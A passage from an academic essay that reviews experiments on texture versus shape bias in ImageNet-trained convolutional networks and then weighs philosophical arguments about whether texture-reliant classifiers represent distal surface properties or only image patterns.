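This calculation excludes answers that match neither category. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) repeated the test with a ResNet-50. Only 65.8% of its answers matched either category, and its shape bias was 21.4%. So it gave the texture category for about 52% of the images, the shape category for about 14%, and something else for the remaining third.

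To find out whether the preference could be changed, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of nearly 80,000. In these pictures the local patterns no longer help to predict the label, but the objects' outlines mostly survive. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training set and the test images, so the result was not just due to the network learning one method's quirks. Its *top-5 accuracy*, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses, was 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the redrawn ones. The cue a network uses therefore depends at least partly on which patterns predict the labels in its training pictures, and the architecture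 does not force it to rely on texture.

### How much a small patch is worth

One possible reason ordinary ImageNet photographs lead a network to texture is that small pieces of them are enough to identify most objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50. They shrank many of the filters so that even the units in the last layer respond to a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores each patch separately for all 1,000 categories and then averages the scores over the picture, so it cannot use the arrangement of patches that are far apart.

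BagNet's top-5 accuracy was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% with 9-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. On the photographs redrawn as paintings, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0%, even after training on such images.

Geirhos and colleagues take such results to mean that a network could in principle solve ImageNet by recognising textures. But a patch need not contain a texture in either sense of the word. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that contributed most to each label. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish they catch. For flamingos they showed beaks, for book jackets the lettering, and for bridegrooms the place where the suit meets the neck. A finger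 is neither a uniform region of an image nor the surface texture of a fish. BagNets show that local features are enough for high accuracy, but those features include small shapes as well as textures.

They also don't show that ordinary networks work the same way. Brendel and Bethge offer some evidence that VGG-16 does. Its category scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. When they used the texture-generating program to scramble photographs while keeping their Gram matrices, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled pictures were hard for people to recognise. But the program is designed to preserve feature statistics of this type of network, so the test may favour VGG-16. They also blanked out several patches at once, and in VGG-16 the effects of patches more than 30 pixels apart simply added up, much as in a BagNet. Deeper and more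 accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image.

An earlier result by Gatys and colleagues is weaker evidence for reliance on texture than it first seems. A simple classifier that received only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.7%, close to the full network's 88.6%. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that VGG-19's units can respond to a region up to 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the input image. Ignoring the positions of such units, as the Gram matrix does, removes little information about shape, because one unit can respond to the layout of a whole object.

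### Textures made of bottles

Another problem is that pictures of many copies of one object typically stand in for the texture of manufactured things. For example, one of the clock "textures" that Geirhos and colleagues used is a cropped photograph of clocks on display in a Hong Kong shop.

When style transfer spreads pieces of a clock over an aeroplane, a network that answers "clock" may have recognised a round dial with numerals and two hands. The test counts this as a texture answer, although the network would be using the shape of a clock. The statistics used in style transfer describe patches up to 156 pixels wide, which are large enough to include features of a whole dial.

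Surface texture would not identify most of these objects either. A knife, an oven and a car door can all have the same smooth steel or paint, so even a network that detected surface texture perfectly could not have relied on it here.

Each texture category contributes 75 images whose shape and texture come from different categories. Eleven of the texture categories are manufactured objects, so up to 825 of the 1,200 images used to calculate shape bias take their texture from pictures of this kind. The other 375 use the coats, skin or plumage of bears, birds, cats, dogs and elephants. Only these 375 show the pattern of a distinctive natural surface, and the published averages mix them with the others.

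### When the background has texture too

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, so the elephant's pattern covers the white background as well as the cat, while the cat's shape occupies only part of the frame. Wolff and Wolff suspected that this imbalance produced much of the texture bias. They replaced everything outside the object in the original conflict images with white and tested the same ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%.

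The white background removes texture and also makes the object's outline stand out. Wolff and Wolff partly separated these effects by putting a landscape photograph behind the object, so that the outline no longer stood against plain white. The shape bias was still 55.2%. When they halved the size of the object on white, it rose to 87.7%. They explain that the area of texture shrinks with the square of the object's size, while the length of its contours shrinks only in proportion. But the network also chose the shape or texture category less often with the small objects, for 57.1% of the images compared with 66.3%.

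In a separate experiment, they trained small networks on pictures that combined simple coloured circles, outlines and patterns, then tested which feature the networks followed when two conflicted. The networks usually followed the feature that took up more pixels, whether it was a colour, shape or texture. Because the pictures were artificial and the networks were smaller than ResNet-50, the results do not settle what ResNet-50 does with photographs. Still, the masking experiment shows that the 22% figure depends heavily on how much of the picture the experimenters cover with texture, so the same network can look texture-biased or shape-biased without further training.

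An earlier control by Geirhos and colleagues provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They cut texture photographs into the shape of an object's silhouette on a white background, and the networks preferred texture less strongly than they did with style-transfer images. These pictures have no contours inside the silhouette, such as the outline of a cat's eyes or the edge of a leg, so they contain less shape information than Wolff and Wolff's masked images.

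### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the conflict tests. The texture cue also carries colours and bits of contour, and it covers the background. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. The researchers therefore used ordinary photographs instead, removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell.

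They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories. To remove shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. This smooths fine variation while leaving strong edges fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people classified the images by choosing from a list of category names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of any photograph.

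The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. Both versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one had a more modern training procedure. CLIP is a model trained on pictures paired with captions.

| | Shape removed (3×3) | Shape removed (6×6) | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
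| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on photographs without texture but only 28% on photographs cut into small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

The 80% and the 28% do not come from equally strong interventions, though. In a separate check on 800 ImageNet images, with almost the same filter setting, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture and shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape, by the researchers' own measures. The network might have lost more if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removed shape. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges not found in natural photographs, and it can break up large wrinkles in a hide as well as legs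 and ears. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it and may introduce artefacts.

The result contradicts the original finding less directly than the paper's title suggests. The conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while the suppression test measures how much worse it performs when one cue is weakened. A network could follow texture whenever texture covers the whole picture and still recognise most objects after a filter has smoothed the texture away. Burgert and colleagues' results do undermine the stronger claim that ResNet-50 can hardly recognise anything without texture.

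The balance between shape and texture also depends on what the images show. When ResNet-50 networks were trained on satellite and aerial pictures, smoothing away texture reduced their accuracy much more than it did for everyday photographs. This may be because categories such as fields and residential areas have few distinctive outlines.

### Cues that people cannot read

Even if a network's preference is real, the conflict images might present one cue too poorly for a fair comparison. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and texture categories of conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another more about shape (Fleiss's kappa of 0.73) than about texture (0.29), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

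This casts doubt on part of the original comparison. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape, because ten further people who were told to ignore the shapes and answer by texture still answered largely by shape. But if people can name fewer than half the textures, some may have clicked on the shape because they could not tell what the texture was. Five people had recognised nearly all of the original texture photographs, so the difficulty probably arises when style transfer combines a texture with another object.

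Kim and colleagues also argue that the texture cues contain some shape information. Some conflict images contain recognisable contours from the texture photograph, as one would expect from pictures of whole bottles and clocks. In a comparison across categories, networks tended to do well on the texture cue in the same categories where they did well on pure shape pictures, such as silhouettes and edge drawings. This is consistent with the texture cue also carrying shape, but it could also mean that some categories are easy to recognise from any cue. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy on the content half of the style transfer, which is supposed to supply shape, correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. So the "shape" in the test may be mostly local contours and not the overall outline.

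Another objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture right on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues found an example among networks trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes. On the conflict images, one such ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for an ordinary one. Yet on a separate set of images that isolate each cue, it scored lower than the ordinary network on both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57).

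Limiting the answers to 16 categories also affects the results. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks on average named the shape correctly for 4% of the conflict images and the texture for 21%, compared with 20% and 30% when limited to the 16 categories. ResNet-50's shape bias fell only slightly, from 22% to about 19%.

The separate set consists of 6,000 pictures of 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah, honeycomb and brain coral, by texture. For the shape pictures, a program drew the object's contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, it cut patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and reordered them. A network's score on a picture is 1 divided by the rank of the right label among its 1,000 predictions,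 so a right label in second place scores 1/2. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. An ordinary ResNet-50 had average scores of 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, which is almost no preference. Some newer models do favour shape. Kim and colleagues tested six versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision models, on this set, and all six favoured shape.

These pictures are better evidence about surfaces in one respect: a patch from inside a cheetah's outline shows the animal's coat, and no category uses a crowd of whole objects as its texture. But no picture in the set contains two conflicting cues, so the scores measure how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which it would follow in a conflict. The results also depend on the choice of categories. The researchers checked their set by testing whether training methods expected to promote shape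 raised the preference for it. The methods did, but when the researchers repeated the check with categories that neither cue clearly identifies, none of the four had a significant effect. Because the researchers validated the set by its agreement with their expectations about these methods, it can't provide independent support for those expectations.

### Measures of the image, not of the hide

The critics have improved the test considerably, but they still define texture by features of the image. Kim and colleagues define it as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of different sizes. Burgert and colleagues describe it as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. They check their filters by measuring *local variance*, which is the spread of brightness within small neighbourhoods of the picture, and *high-frequency energy*, which is the amount of rapid change from pixel to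 pixel.

Both numbers can change when the surface does not. At a fixed exposure, the variance in brightness of the matt sheet of shallow ridges triples when the lamp moves from 30 to 60 degrees from overhead. The variance is zero when the lamp is directly overhead, so by this measure the sheet then has no texture. The bilateral filter's output also depends on the lighting. A wrinkle in a hide can make an edge strong enough to survive the filter under a low lamp, but the filter would smooth away more of the same wrinkle under an overcast sky. The experiment would then treat the wrinkle partly as a shape cue in the first photograph and as texture in the second.

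This is not a problem if the aim is to describe how a network responds to pictures. The experiments give fairly good evidence that ResNet-50 and the other older networks respond strongly to local patterns, that these patterns can outweigh an object's outline when they fill the frame, and that training changes the balance between the two. The evidence for a preference for texture over shape is weaker, because the size of the preference depends on the background, the categories and the method of counting answers.

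None of the experiments, however, varies a surface. The picture of the cat with elephant hide contains only pixels that share some statistics with one photograph of hide, taken from one distance in one light, so there are no actual folds for the network to detect correctly or incorrectly. When a network answers "elephant", we learn that those statistics, together with whatever else style transfer carried over, are enough to produce the answer. We don't learn whether the network would give the same answer to the same hide at three times the distance or in different light, or whether it could distinguish the hide from cracked mud with similar statistics. The conflict images could not have tested either ability, because they use only three texture photographs per category.

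## The argument that texture-reliant classifiers track a property of surfaces

The conflict images have no real hide behind them, but the photographs from which ResNet-50 learned the label "Indian elephant" do. An animal with folds in its skin stood in front of the camera. Someone could therefore argue that a classifier that goes by texture responds to the world as much as a person who goes by shape:

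1. Surfaces have textures, and a surface's texture is a distal property, just as an object's shape is.
2. Some textures are reliable marks of a kind of thing, as wrinkled grey hide is of elephants.
3. A classifier that answers "elephant" to a photograph of elephant hide is responding to such a mark.
4. So when a classifier goes by texture and a person goes by shape, they have chosen different distal properties.

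"Chosen" means only that one cue settles the answer where the other could have done so.

The full argument is a reconstruction, though several authors hold parts of it. Gibson claims in a 1971 manuscript that textures belong to surfaces. Baker and colleagues come close to the next two steps. They note that texture and shape are often highly correlated in natural images, and that a network's sensitivity to texture or colour "may reflect a valid use of information in its training history". Bowers and colleagues also hold that shape and texture go together in the natural world, but they warn that a network could therefore predict brain activity well by using texture where the brain uses shape. The argument depends on moving from the claim that texture is useful information about the label to the claim that it is a distal property the classifier tracks, and none of these authors makes that move.

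### Which kinds have a texture of their own

It is plausible that texture identifies elephants, zebras and pineapples, but much less plausible that it identifies knives, ovens or most of the other manufactured objects in the conflict test.

How reliably a texture marks a category also depends on which other categories are possible. Suppose wrinkled grey texture appears in 90% of elephant photographs and in 0.1% of the photographs in every other category, and all categories are equally common. With 16 categories, the share of photographs with that texture that show elephants is 0.9 / (0.9 + 15 × 0.001), or about 98%. With 1,000 categories it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.001), or about 47%, although the elephants' hide is the same. The reliability of a shape depends on the other categories in the same way.

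Baker and colleagues found some evidence that VGG-19 relies more on texture for animals than for manufactured objects. They filled silhouettes of 20 animals and 20 manufactured objects with the texture of something else, for example a teapot with a golf ball's dimples or a camel with a zebra's stripes. VGG-19 scored the shape's label above the texture's label for 14 of the objects but only 3 of the animals. On average, the shape's label scored 17.9% for the objects and 1.75% for the animals. A supporter of the argument could explain this difference by the fact that an animal's outline changes whenever it lies down or turns round, while its coat stays the same, so the network learned to ignore animal outlines.

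The rest of the experiment supports the argument less well. The network ranked the texture's label first for only 4 of the 40 pictures, and gave it an average score below 4% for both animals and objects. So these textures, when cut to the outline of something else, were weak cues even for a network that supposedly relies on them.

*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) proposes a way to measure such links across many textures. It counts how often a classifier assigns each object label to each kind of texture in the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of texture photographs. The counts show which textures a network links to which objects. These links need not hold in the world, and the paper reports that unexpected ones can expose biases in the training data. If most training photographs of one dog breed showed it on a woven rug, a network might link woven patterns to that breed. The weave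 would be a real texture of a real surface, and so a distal property, but it would belong to the rug rather than the dog.

### What it takes to respond to a mark

For the argument to work, a classifier's label for a photograph of hide must depend on the hide's texture in particular, with something like perceptual constancy when the light or the distance changes. Any such classifier responds to the hide in the sense that the hide helps cause the pixel values, but the sun and the lens also help cause them, and we would not say that the network tracks the lens.

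A network can predict labels very well without any such dependence. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2020, in which Malhotra, Evans and Bowers inserted single pixels or small clouds of pixels into photographs so that the pixels correlated with the category. The networks could have learned the categories from the subjects of the photographs, but they learned to rely on the pixels, even when a single pixel was nearly invisible to a person. The inserted pixels belong to no surface in the scene, yet they are as valid a source of information about the label as the wrinkles in a hide. So "valid use of information" about the label does not by itself show that a network tracks a distal property.

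A later experiment by the same group makes it doubtful that networks favour texture as such. The researchers invented objects whose category could be predicted from their shape or from one other feature, such as the position of a patch or the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all, while networks relied on the other feature. Even a ResNet-50 that the researchers had first trained to favour shape did this, including when they froze 49 of its 50 layers before it learned the new objects. The position of a patch isn't a texture, so perhaps what people call texture bias is partly a tendency to use whatever simple feature predicts the label, which in photographs happens to be texture.

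Elephant hide may still differ from an inserted pixel in the way the argument requires, since hide is physically connected to the pattern in the picture, and that connection holds outside the training set. But training rewarded only correct labels, so it did not separately favour patterns that come from surfaces.

### The same demand applied to shape

A supporter of the argument can reply that nobody holds shape to this standard. The conflict picture contains no cat-shaped body, only edges on a flat grid, which are as proximal as the wrinkles and ambiguous in the same way. A tilted round plate and an oval plate facing the camera can produce the same ellipse, and a cat's outline could come from a cat, a stuffed toy or a piece of cut-out card. If this ambiguity makes the wrinkles a mere image pattern, it does the same to the outline. If the outline is still evidence of a distal shape because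 cats usually produce it, then the wrinkles are equally evidence of hide. Calling one cue distal and the other proximal therefore requires a further reason.

This is the argument's strongest support, and some results on training fit it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks learn to classify ambiguous images by shape at least as easily as by texture. Training on images with distorted colours, noise and blur substantially reduced texture bias, while training on randomly cropped images increased it. Cropping probably has this effect because it often cuts off an animal's outline but leaves plenty of its coat.

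But parity only requires treating the two cues the same way, and it doesn't settle which way. One could conclude that networks track hides and cat shapes, or equally that they track wrinkly patterns and edge patterns, and nothing beyond the image.

For older networks, the evidence on shape points towards the second conclusion. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues rearranged parts of silhouettes, which kept many local stretches of outline but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead roughened the contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks have access to local relations between edges but not to an object's overall shape.

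They also suspect that the networks do not distinguish an object's *bounding contour*, the line where the object meets the background, from any other edge. In a photograph of a zebra, a stripe and the line of the back both make edges, but only the line of the back marks where the animal ends. A system that used edges to detect distal shape would need to distinguish the two. If these networks don't, their shape cue is a poor model for a distal cue, and giving their texture cue the same standing is weak support for calling it distal.

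### What people do with an outline

Malhotra and colleagues offer a reason to treat the human use of shape differently, building on experiments that Hummel and Stankiewicz published in 1996. Participants learned to recognise figures made of connected lines, then saw altered versions. In one type of alteration, a single line moved from below the line it joined to above it, or the reverse. In the other, two lines moved but all such relations stayed the same. Across five experiments, people often mistook the figures with two moved lines for the originals but rarely made this mistake when a relation had changed. Someone comparing the images point by point would have done the opposite, because moving two lines changed more pixels.

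Networks that learned the original figures mistook both types of altered figure for them, even after explicit training on such relations. In the 2023 paper, Malhotra and colleagues made relations the only feature that identified each category, and the networks still did not become more sensitive to relations in general. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological experiments adapted for networks, includes a version of the line-figure test that does not depend on labels. Researchers compare a network's internal activity for an original figure with its activity for each altered one. If the network resembled people, its activity for the original would be more similar to its activity for the figure that keeps the relations than for the figure that changes them.

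Malhotra and colleagues explain the human result by saying that people build a representation of a distal object from the retinal image. People therefore register a change in the relations between lines as a change in the object, but not a shift that preserves those relations. This explanation agrees with the standard view of perception that Burge and Burge defend. In an earlier preprint, *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, Malhotra, Dujmovic and colleagues grant that a bias towards shape is desirable in a model of human vision, so their complaint is about the kind of shape that networks use.

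If this explanation is right, the parity claim does not hold in general. The outline is proximal for both the person and the network, but the person then uses it to work out what object is there. This is a reason to call the shape cue distal for humans, and it does not apply to the network's use of texture.

Other explanations are possible, however. "Above" and "below" are relations between lines on the page, so a system could be sensitive to them without representing any object behind the page. The experiments show fairly clearly that people encode relations between parts. We can only infer that people attribute these relations to a distal object, although the failure of training to produce the same sensitivity in networks gives this inference some support.

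The line-figure experiments also provide little direct evidence about texture. Sand and fur have no small set of parts whose arrangement identifies them, so a system could ignore relations between parts and still respond to the texture of a surface. But the experiments do prevent the supporter from defending texture classification by likening it to human shape perception. The supporter needs separate evidence about texture, most obviously evidence of perceptual constancy. *Structure constancy* (Green, 2015) distinguishes two forms of constancy. In the weak form, a perceiver recovers the same property under two different conditions. In the strong form, the perceiver also represents that the property is shared, or has stayed the same, while the proximal stimulus changed. ResNet-50 takes one picture at a time and has no output for "same texture as in the last picture", so tests of its labels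 could reveal weak constancy at most.

The result of Malhotra and colleagues also does not apply to all networks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* tested models trained on sequences of images from several viewpoints and on information about how the viewer moved. On an odd-one-out task that requires judging three-dimensional shape, where standard vision models fall well short of people, these models matched the performance of 350 participants without any training on the task. Measures from the models also predicted which mistakes people made and how long they took. Matching people on a test does not prove that the models represent distal shape as people do, but it makes that hard to deny outright. Malhotra and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks that learn to classify objects, as the networks in the original conflict experiment did.

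### Toys of wood, cloth and sponge

Psychologists compared shape with texture long before anyone tested networks, and they used real objects. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the best-known study in 1988. According to an article in Scientific American, the researcher called a wooden toy a "dax" and then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but a different size, some had the same size but were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher held up one toy and asked whether it was a dax, or held up two and asked which one was. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, two- and three-year-olds and adults extended the name to toys of the same shape, whatever their texture or size.

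The texture in this experiment is clearly a property of the objects themselves. A sponge toy has holes whatever the lighting or viewing angle, and no image statistic defines it as sponge. The children therefore did what the argument claims networks do, which is to rely on one of two properties of real objects. They could presumably see that sponge isn't wood, so their reliance on shape doesn't show that they couldn't perceive texture. By the same reasoning, a classifier's reliance on texture doesn't show that it can't detect properties of objects.

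That helps the argument a little, but the two kinds of experiment are otherwise different. The children had the toys in front of them, while the people and networks in the conflict test had only a picture that combined two others. The children also had to decide how far a new word extends, whereas the task in the conflict test was to name a familiar animal after a brief glimpse.

Which property is relevant also depends on what is being named. Other word-learning experiments found that children extend the names of non-solid substances by material instead of shape, which fits Gibson's division between objects and substances. "Indian elephant" is the name of a kind of object, so a critic can accept that a network that classifies by hide is using a distal property and still object that it is the wrong property for that label. The objection would not apply to the names of substances, such as Gibson's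 examples of milk and sand.

### A cat that no camera photographed

The network that classified the stylised cat gave "elephant" a score of 63.9%. Its three highest labels, none of them a cat, together accounted for 99.9%. It is not obvious what, if anything, the network got wrong, because no cat with elephant skin was ever photographed. Toys and ordinary photographs don't raise this problem.

One answer is that the network misperceived a depicted surface, since people see things in pictures and this picture may show a cat with wrinkled skin. But if so, the network was right about the texture and wrong about the animal, so its error did not concern the surface. It is also doubtful that the picture shows wrinkled skin. Viewers who see brushstrokes across a painted house don't conclude that the house itself is covered in strokes. Style transfer imitates the look of paintings, so someone could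 as easily take the wrinkles as part of how an ordinary cat is drawn. The wrinkles also cover the background, where there is no animal.

To misperceive a surface, a system must assign the texture to some surface. Human vision does something like this. Bowers and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Krauskopf in which people looked at a green disc inside a red ring. When the apparatus held the edge between them still on the retina, the edge faded and people saw one red disc, although green light was still arriving from the centre. The colour they saw there depended on where the visual system placed the surface's boundary. ResNet-50 has no comparable step that assigns colour or texture to a bounded surface. Because its final stage averages over the whole picture, the output does not record whether the wrinkles belonged to the cat or to the wall behind it.

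Another answer is that the network correctly detected a pattern in the image, one that the style-transfer program put there. But then a classifier can hardly ever be wrong, because some image pattern produces every label it returns. Bowers and colleagues reproduce images that look like nothing familiar to people but that a network assigns to a category with over 99% confidence, and those labels would count as correct too. Yet the training algorithm changes the filters because some labels are wrong, and the label "elephant" is wrong when the photograph shows no elephant, whatever patterns it contains.

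It seems more accurate to say that the network did neither. Consider a birdwatcher who hears a nightingale's song from a loudspeaker in a garden. Her hearing is fine, and a nightingale did once produce the song, but there is no nightingale in the garden. Similarly, the wrinkles in the stylised picture come from a real hide by way of a photograph, but they don't indicate that a hide is present. Unlike the network, the birdwatcher has made a mistake, because she believes there is a nightingale in the garden. No scene exists that could make "cat" or "elephant" the true answer for the stylised cat, and the test only records which source photograph the label matches.

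Computer-generated scenes avoid some of this uncertainty. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues made 120,000 pictures of three-dimensional object models with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. Some pictures have shading and *attached shadows*, the dark areas where a surface turns away from the light, and some do not. The researchers point out that shading and the contours inside an object convey its shape, as well as the outline. The program assigns the texture to a particular modelled surface, so there is a fact about which object has it, at least within the model.

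### Three things the answer could be about

The argument tends to run together three candidates for what a texture-reliant classifier represents: the texture of the surface, the kind "elephant", and the pattern in the image. They usually occur together, but they can come apart:

| What the network receives | Elephant-hide texture in the scene? | Elephant in the scene? | Usual wrinkle pattern in the image? |
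|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an elephant's flank, close up, in sunlight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same flank, so far away that the folds blur | Yes | Yes | No |
| Close-up of a bag made of elephant leather | Yes | No | Yes |
| Close-up of wallpaper printed with a photograph of hide | No | No | Yes |
| Stylised cat | No | No | Roughly |

The classifier's output is most naturally read as being about a kind of thing, since "Indian elephant" names a kind and training raised that score for photographs labelled as showing one. On this reading, "elephant" is a mistake for the leather bag, even though a real and unaltered texture prompted it. Texture is evidence for the answer rather than its subject, just as a rash is evidence for a diagnosis of measles.

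The claim that a classifier tracks surface texture is therefore best understood as a claim about its internal states, the feature maps that its output draws on. Those states might represent wrinkled skin, which would make them accurate for the bag but not for the wallpaper. They might instead represent a wrinkly arrangement of light and dark, which would make them accurate for both. The label "elephant" for a sunlit flank is consistent with either possibility, as is the label for the stylised cat. For human vision, Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* takes the usual view that such states represent the distal property, here the surface rather than the image. Whether the same is true of a network depends on what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

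If its premises hold, the argument shows that texture can be a distal target, so a low shape bias alone doesn't show that a network responds only to its input. But the argument doesn't show that ResNet-50 detects folds, because a network whose internal states represented only a pattern of light and dark would also have answered "elephant" to the photograph of hide.

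## The reply that networks respond to image patterns correlated with surfaces

Someone can accept that texture is a property of surfaces such as hides and still deny that ResNet-50 detects it. According to this reply, the network detects an arrangement of light and dark that elephant hide usually produces in photographs. That arrangement is enough to produce the label "elephant", since the network gave this label to the stylised cat image, which contained no hide. The success of BagNets, and of classifiers that receive only Gram matrices, also suggests that local patterns and their statistics are enough for much of what these networks do.

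Defenders of the reply can also argue that the wrinkles predict elephants only because the network's training photographs link the two. If someone trained a second ResNet-50 on a collection in which every picture with the wrinkled grey pattern showed printed wallpaper and had the label "wallpaper", that network could learn much the same filters and connect them to "wallpaper" instead.

But people also respond to such patterns when there is no surface. In the roughness experiments, observers saw bumpy sheets in computer-generated pictures. If responding to a pattern without a surface showed that we respond only to the pattern, then nobody would ever have seen a rough surface, because the right light on the retinas would always have produced the same experience. We don't usually draw that conclusion. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, imagine a scorpion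 hunter who swings his net at a plastic scorpion. We would say that he mistook a toy for a scorpion, not that he correctly detected a scorpion-like pattern on his retinas.

The point about training photographs has the same weakness. Adams and Maher summarise an account by the philosopher Tyler Burge, on which the visual system interprets an ambiguous retinal image by disregarding unlikely causes. Few table-like objects keep changing shape, so when someone walks round a table, the system attributes the changing image to one rigid table. In a world full of rubbery tables, the same response would often be wrong. Human sight therefore also depends on which things have usually occurred together.

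The critic therefore needs to identify some further difference between the network's response and a person's, though this doesn't show that the network detects hides. Several theories of representation propose such a difference.

### A unit that fires for elephant skin

A theory of mental content tries to explain why a mental state is about one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of seeing a chair across a room. The viewer represents a solid object at a distance, not a stream of light or a pattern of retinal firing. Otherwise, the viewer would not try to walk over and sit on the chair. The *distality problem* is how to explain why the state represents the distant object rather than a nearer cause.

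We can compare the theories using a hypothetical unit in one of ResNet-50's later layers that fires, meaning its value passes some threshold, for most photographs of elephant skin and few other photographs. Every link in the causal chain from the folds in the skin to the early feature maps helps make the unit fire, so we can't settle what it represents by asking what reliably makes it fire.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* distinguishes the distality problem from the vertical problem. Some cells in a toad's midbrain fire when a worm crawls past. Philosophers disagree about whether the firing represents a worm, a snack or a small elongated thing moving lengthwise, all of which describe the object in front of the toad. Garson calls this the vertical problem. The distality problem is why the firing represents that object rather than a worm-shaped patch on the retina.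 For the unit, the choice between "wrinkled skin" and "elephant" is a vertical problem, and the choice between "wrinkled skin" and "wrinkly image" is a distality problem. The dispute over texture is mostly about distality.

One kind of theory relies only on statistical dependence. Chris Eliasmith proposed that a neural response represents whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it. Suppose that 1,000 training photographs show elephant hide and that 900 of these contain the wrinkly pattern, the rest being too distant or blurred. Another 600 photographs, of bark and dried mud, also contain the pattern. A unit that fires exactly when the pattern is present fires for 100% of the photographs with the pattern and 90% of those with hide. Of the photographs that make it fire, 100% contain the pattern and 60% show hide. The unit's response is more closely tied to the pattern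 than to hide on both measures, so on Eliasmith's proposal it represents the pattern. The same would hold with other numbers, because the network computes the unit's value from the pixels, and nothing earlier in the causal chain can have a higher statistical dependence with that value than the pixels do.

The critic could welcome this result, but it would also apply to people. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián criticize such theories for tending to pick out causes that are too near. They also object that statistical theories make content depend on how common things are. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, so a bird that avoids bees will avoid droneflies too. If each insect is equally likely to trigger the bird's alarm and 60% of them are droneflies, most alarms come from droneflies, yet it is hard to explain why the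 bird stays away unless the alarm means something like "bee". Similarly, if we considered only surfaces as candidates for what a unit represents, adding enough photographs of dried mud to the training collection could turn a hide unit into a mud unit, even if every filter stayed the same.

### Functions that come from training

Many philosophers add the idea of a *function*, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. A damaged heart still has that function, so a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. On teleological theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating or responding to, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

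Most of these theories explain functions by a history of selection. Karen Neander defined a body part's function as what it did in the organism's ancestors that increased their fitness and caused natural selection to favour the genes for it. A network has no genes or ancestors in this sense. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes accounts that would admit trained systems more easily. Fred Dretske appealed to conditioning and David Papineau to learning. Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction, as long as some items last longer than others. Nicholas Shea holds that functions can come from individual learning or from a designer.

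Training a network may not count as selection even in Garson's loose sense, because the algorithm repeatedly adjusts every filter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, rather than choosing between rival units and discarding the losers. Accounts of function based on learning fit this process better, and for the rest of this comparison it's reasonable to grant that the unit has some function.

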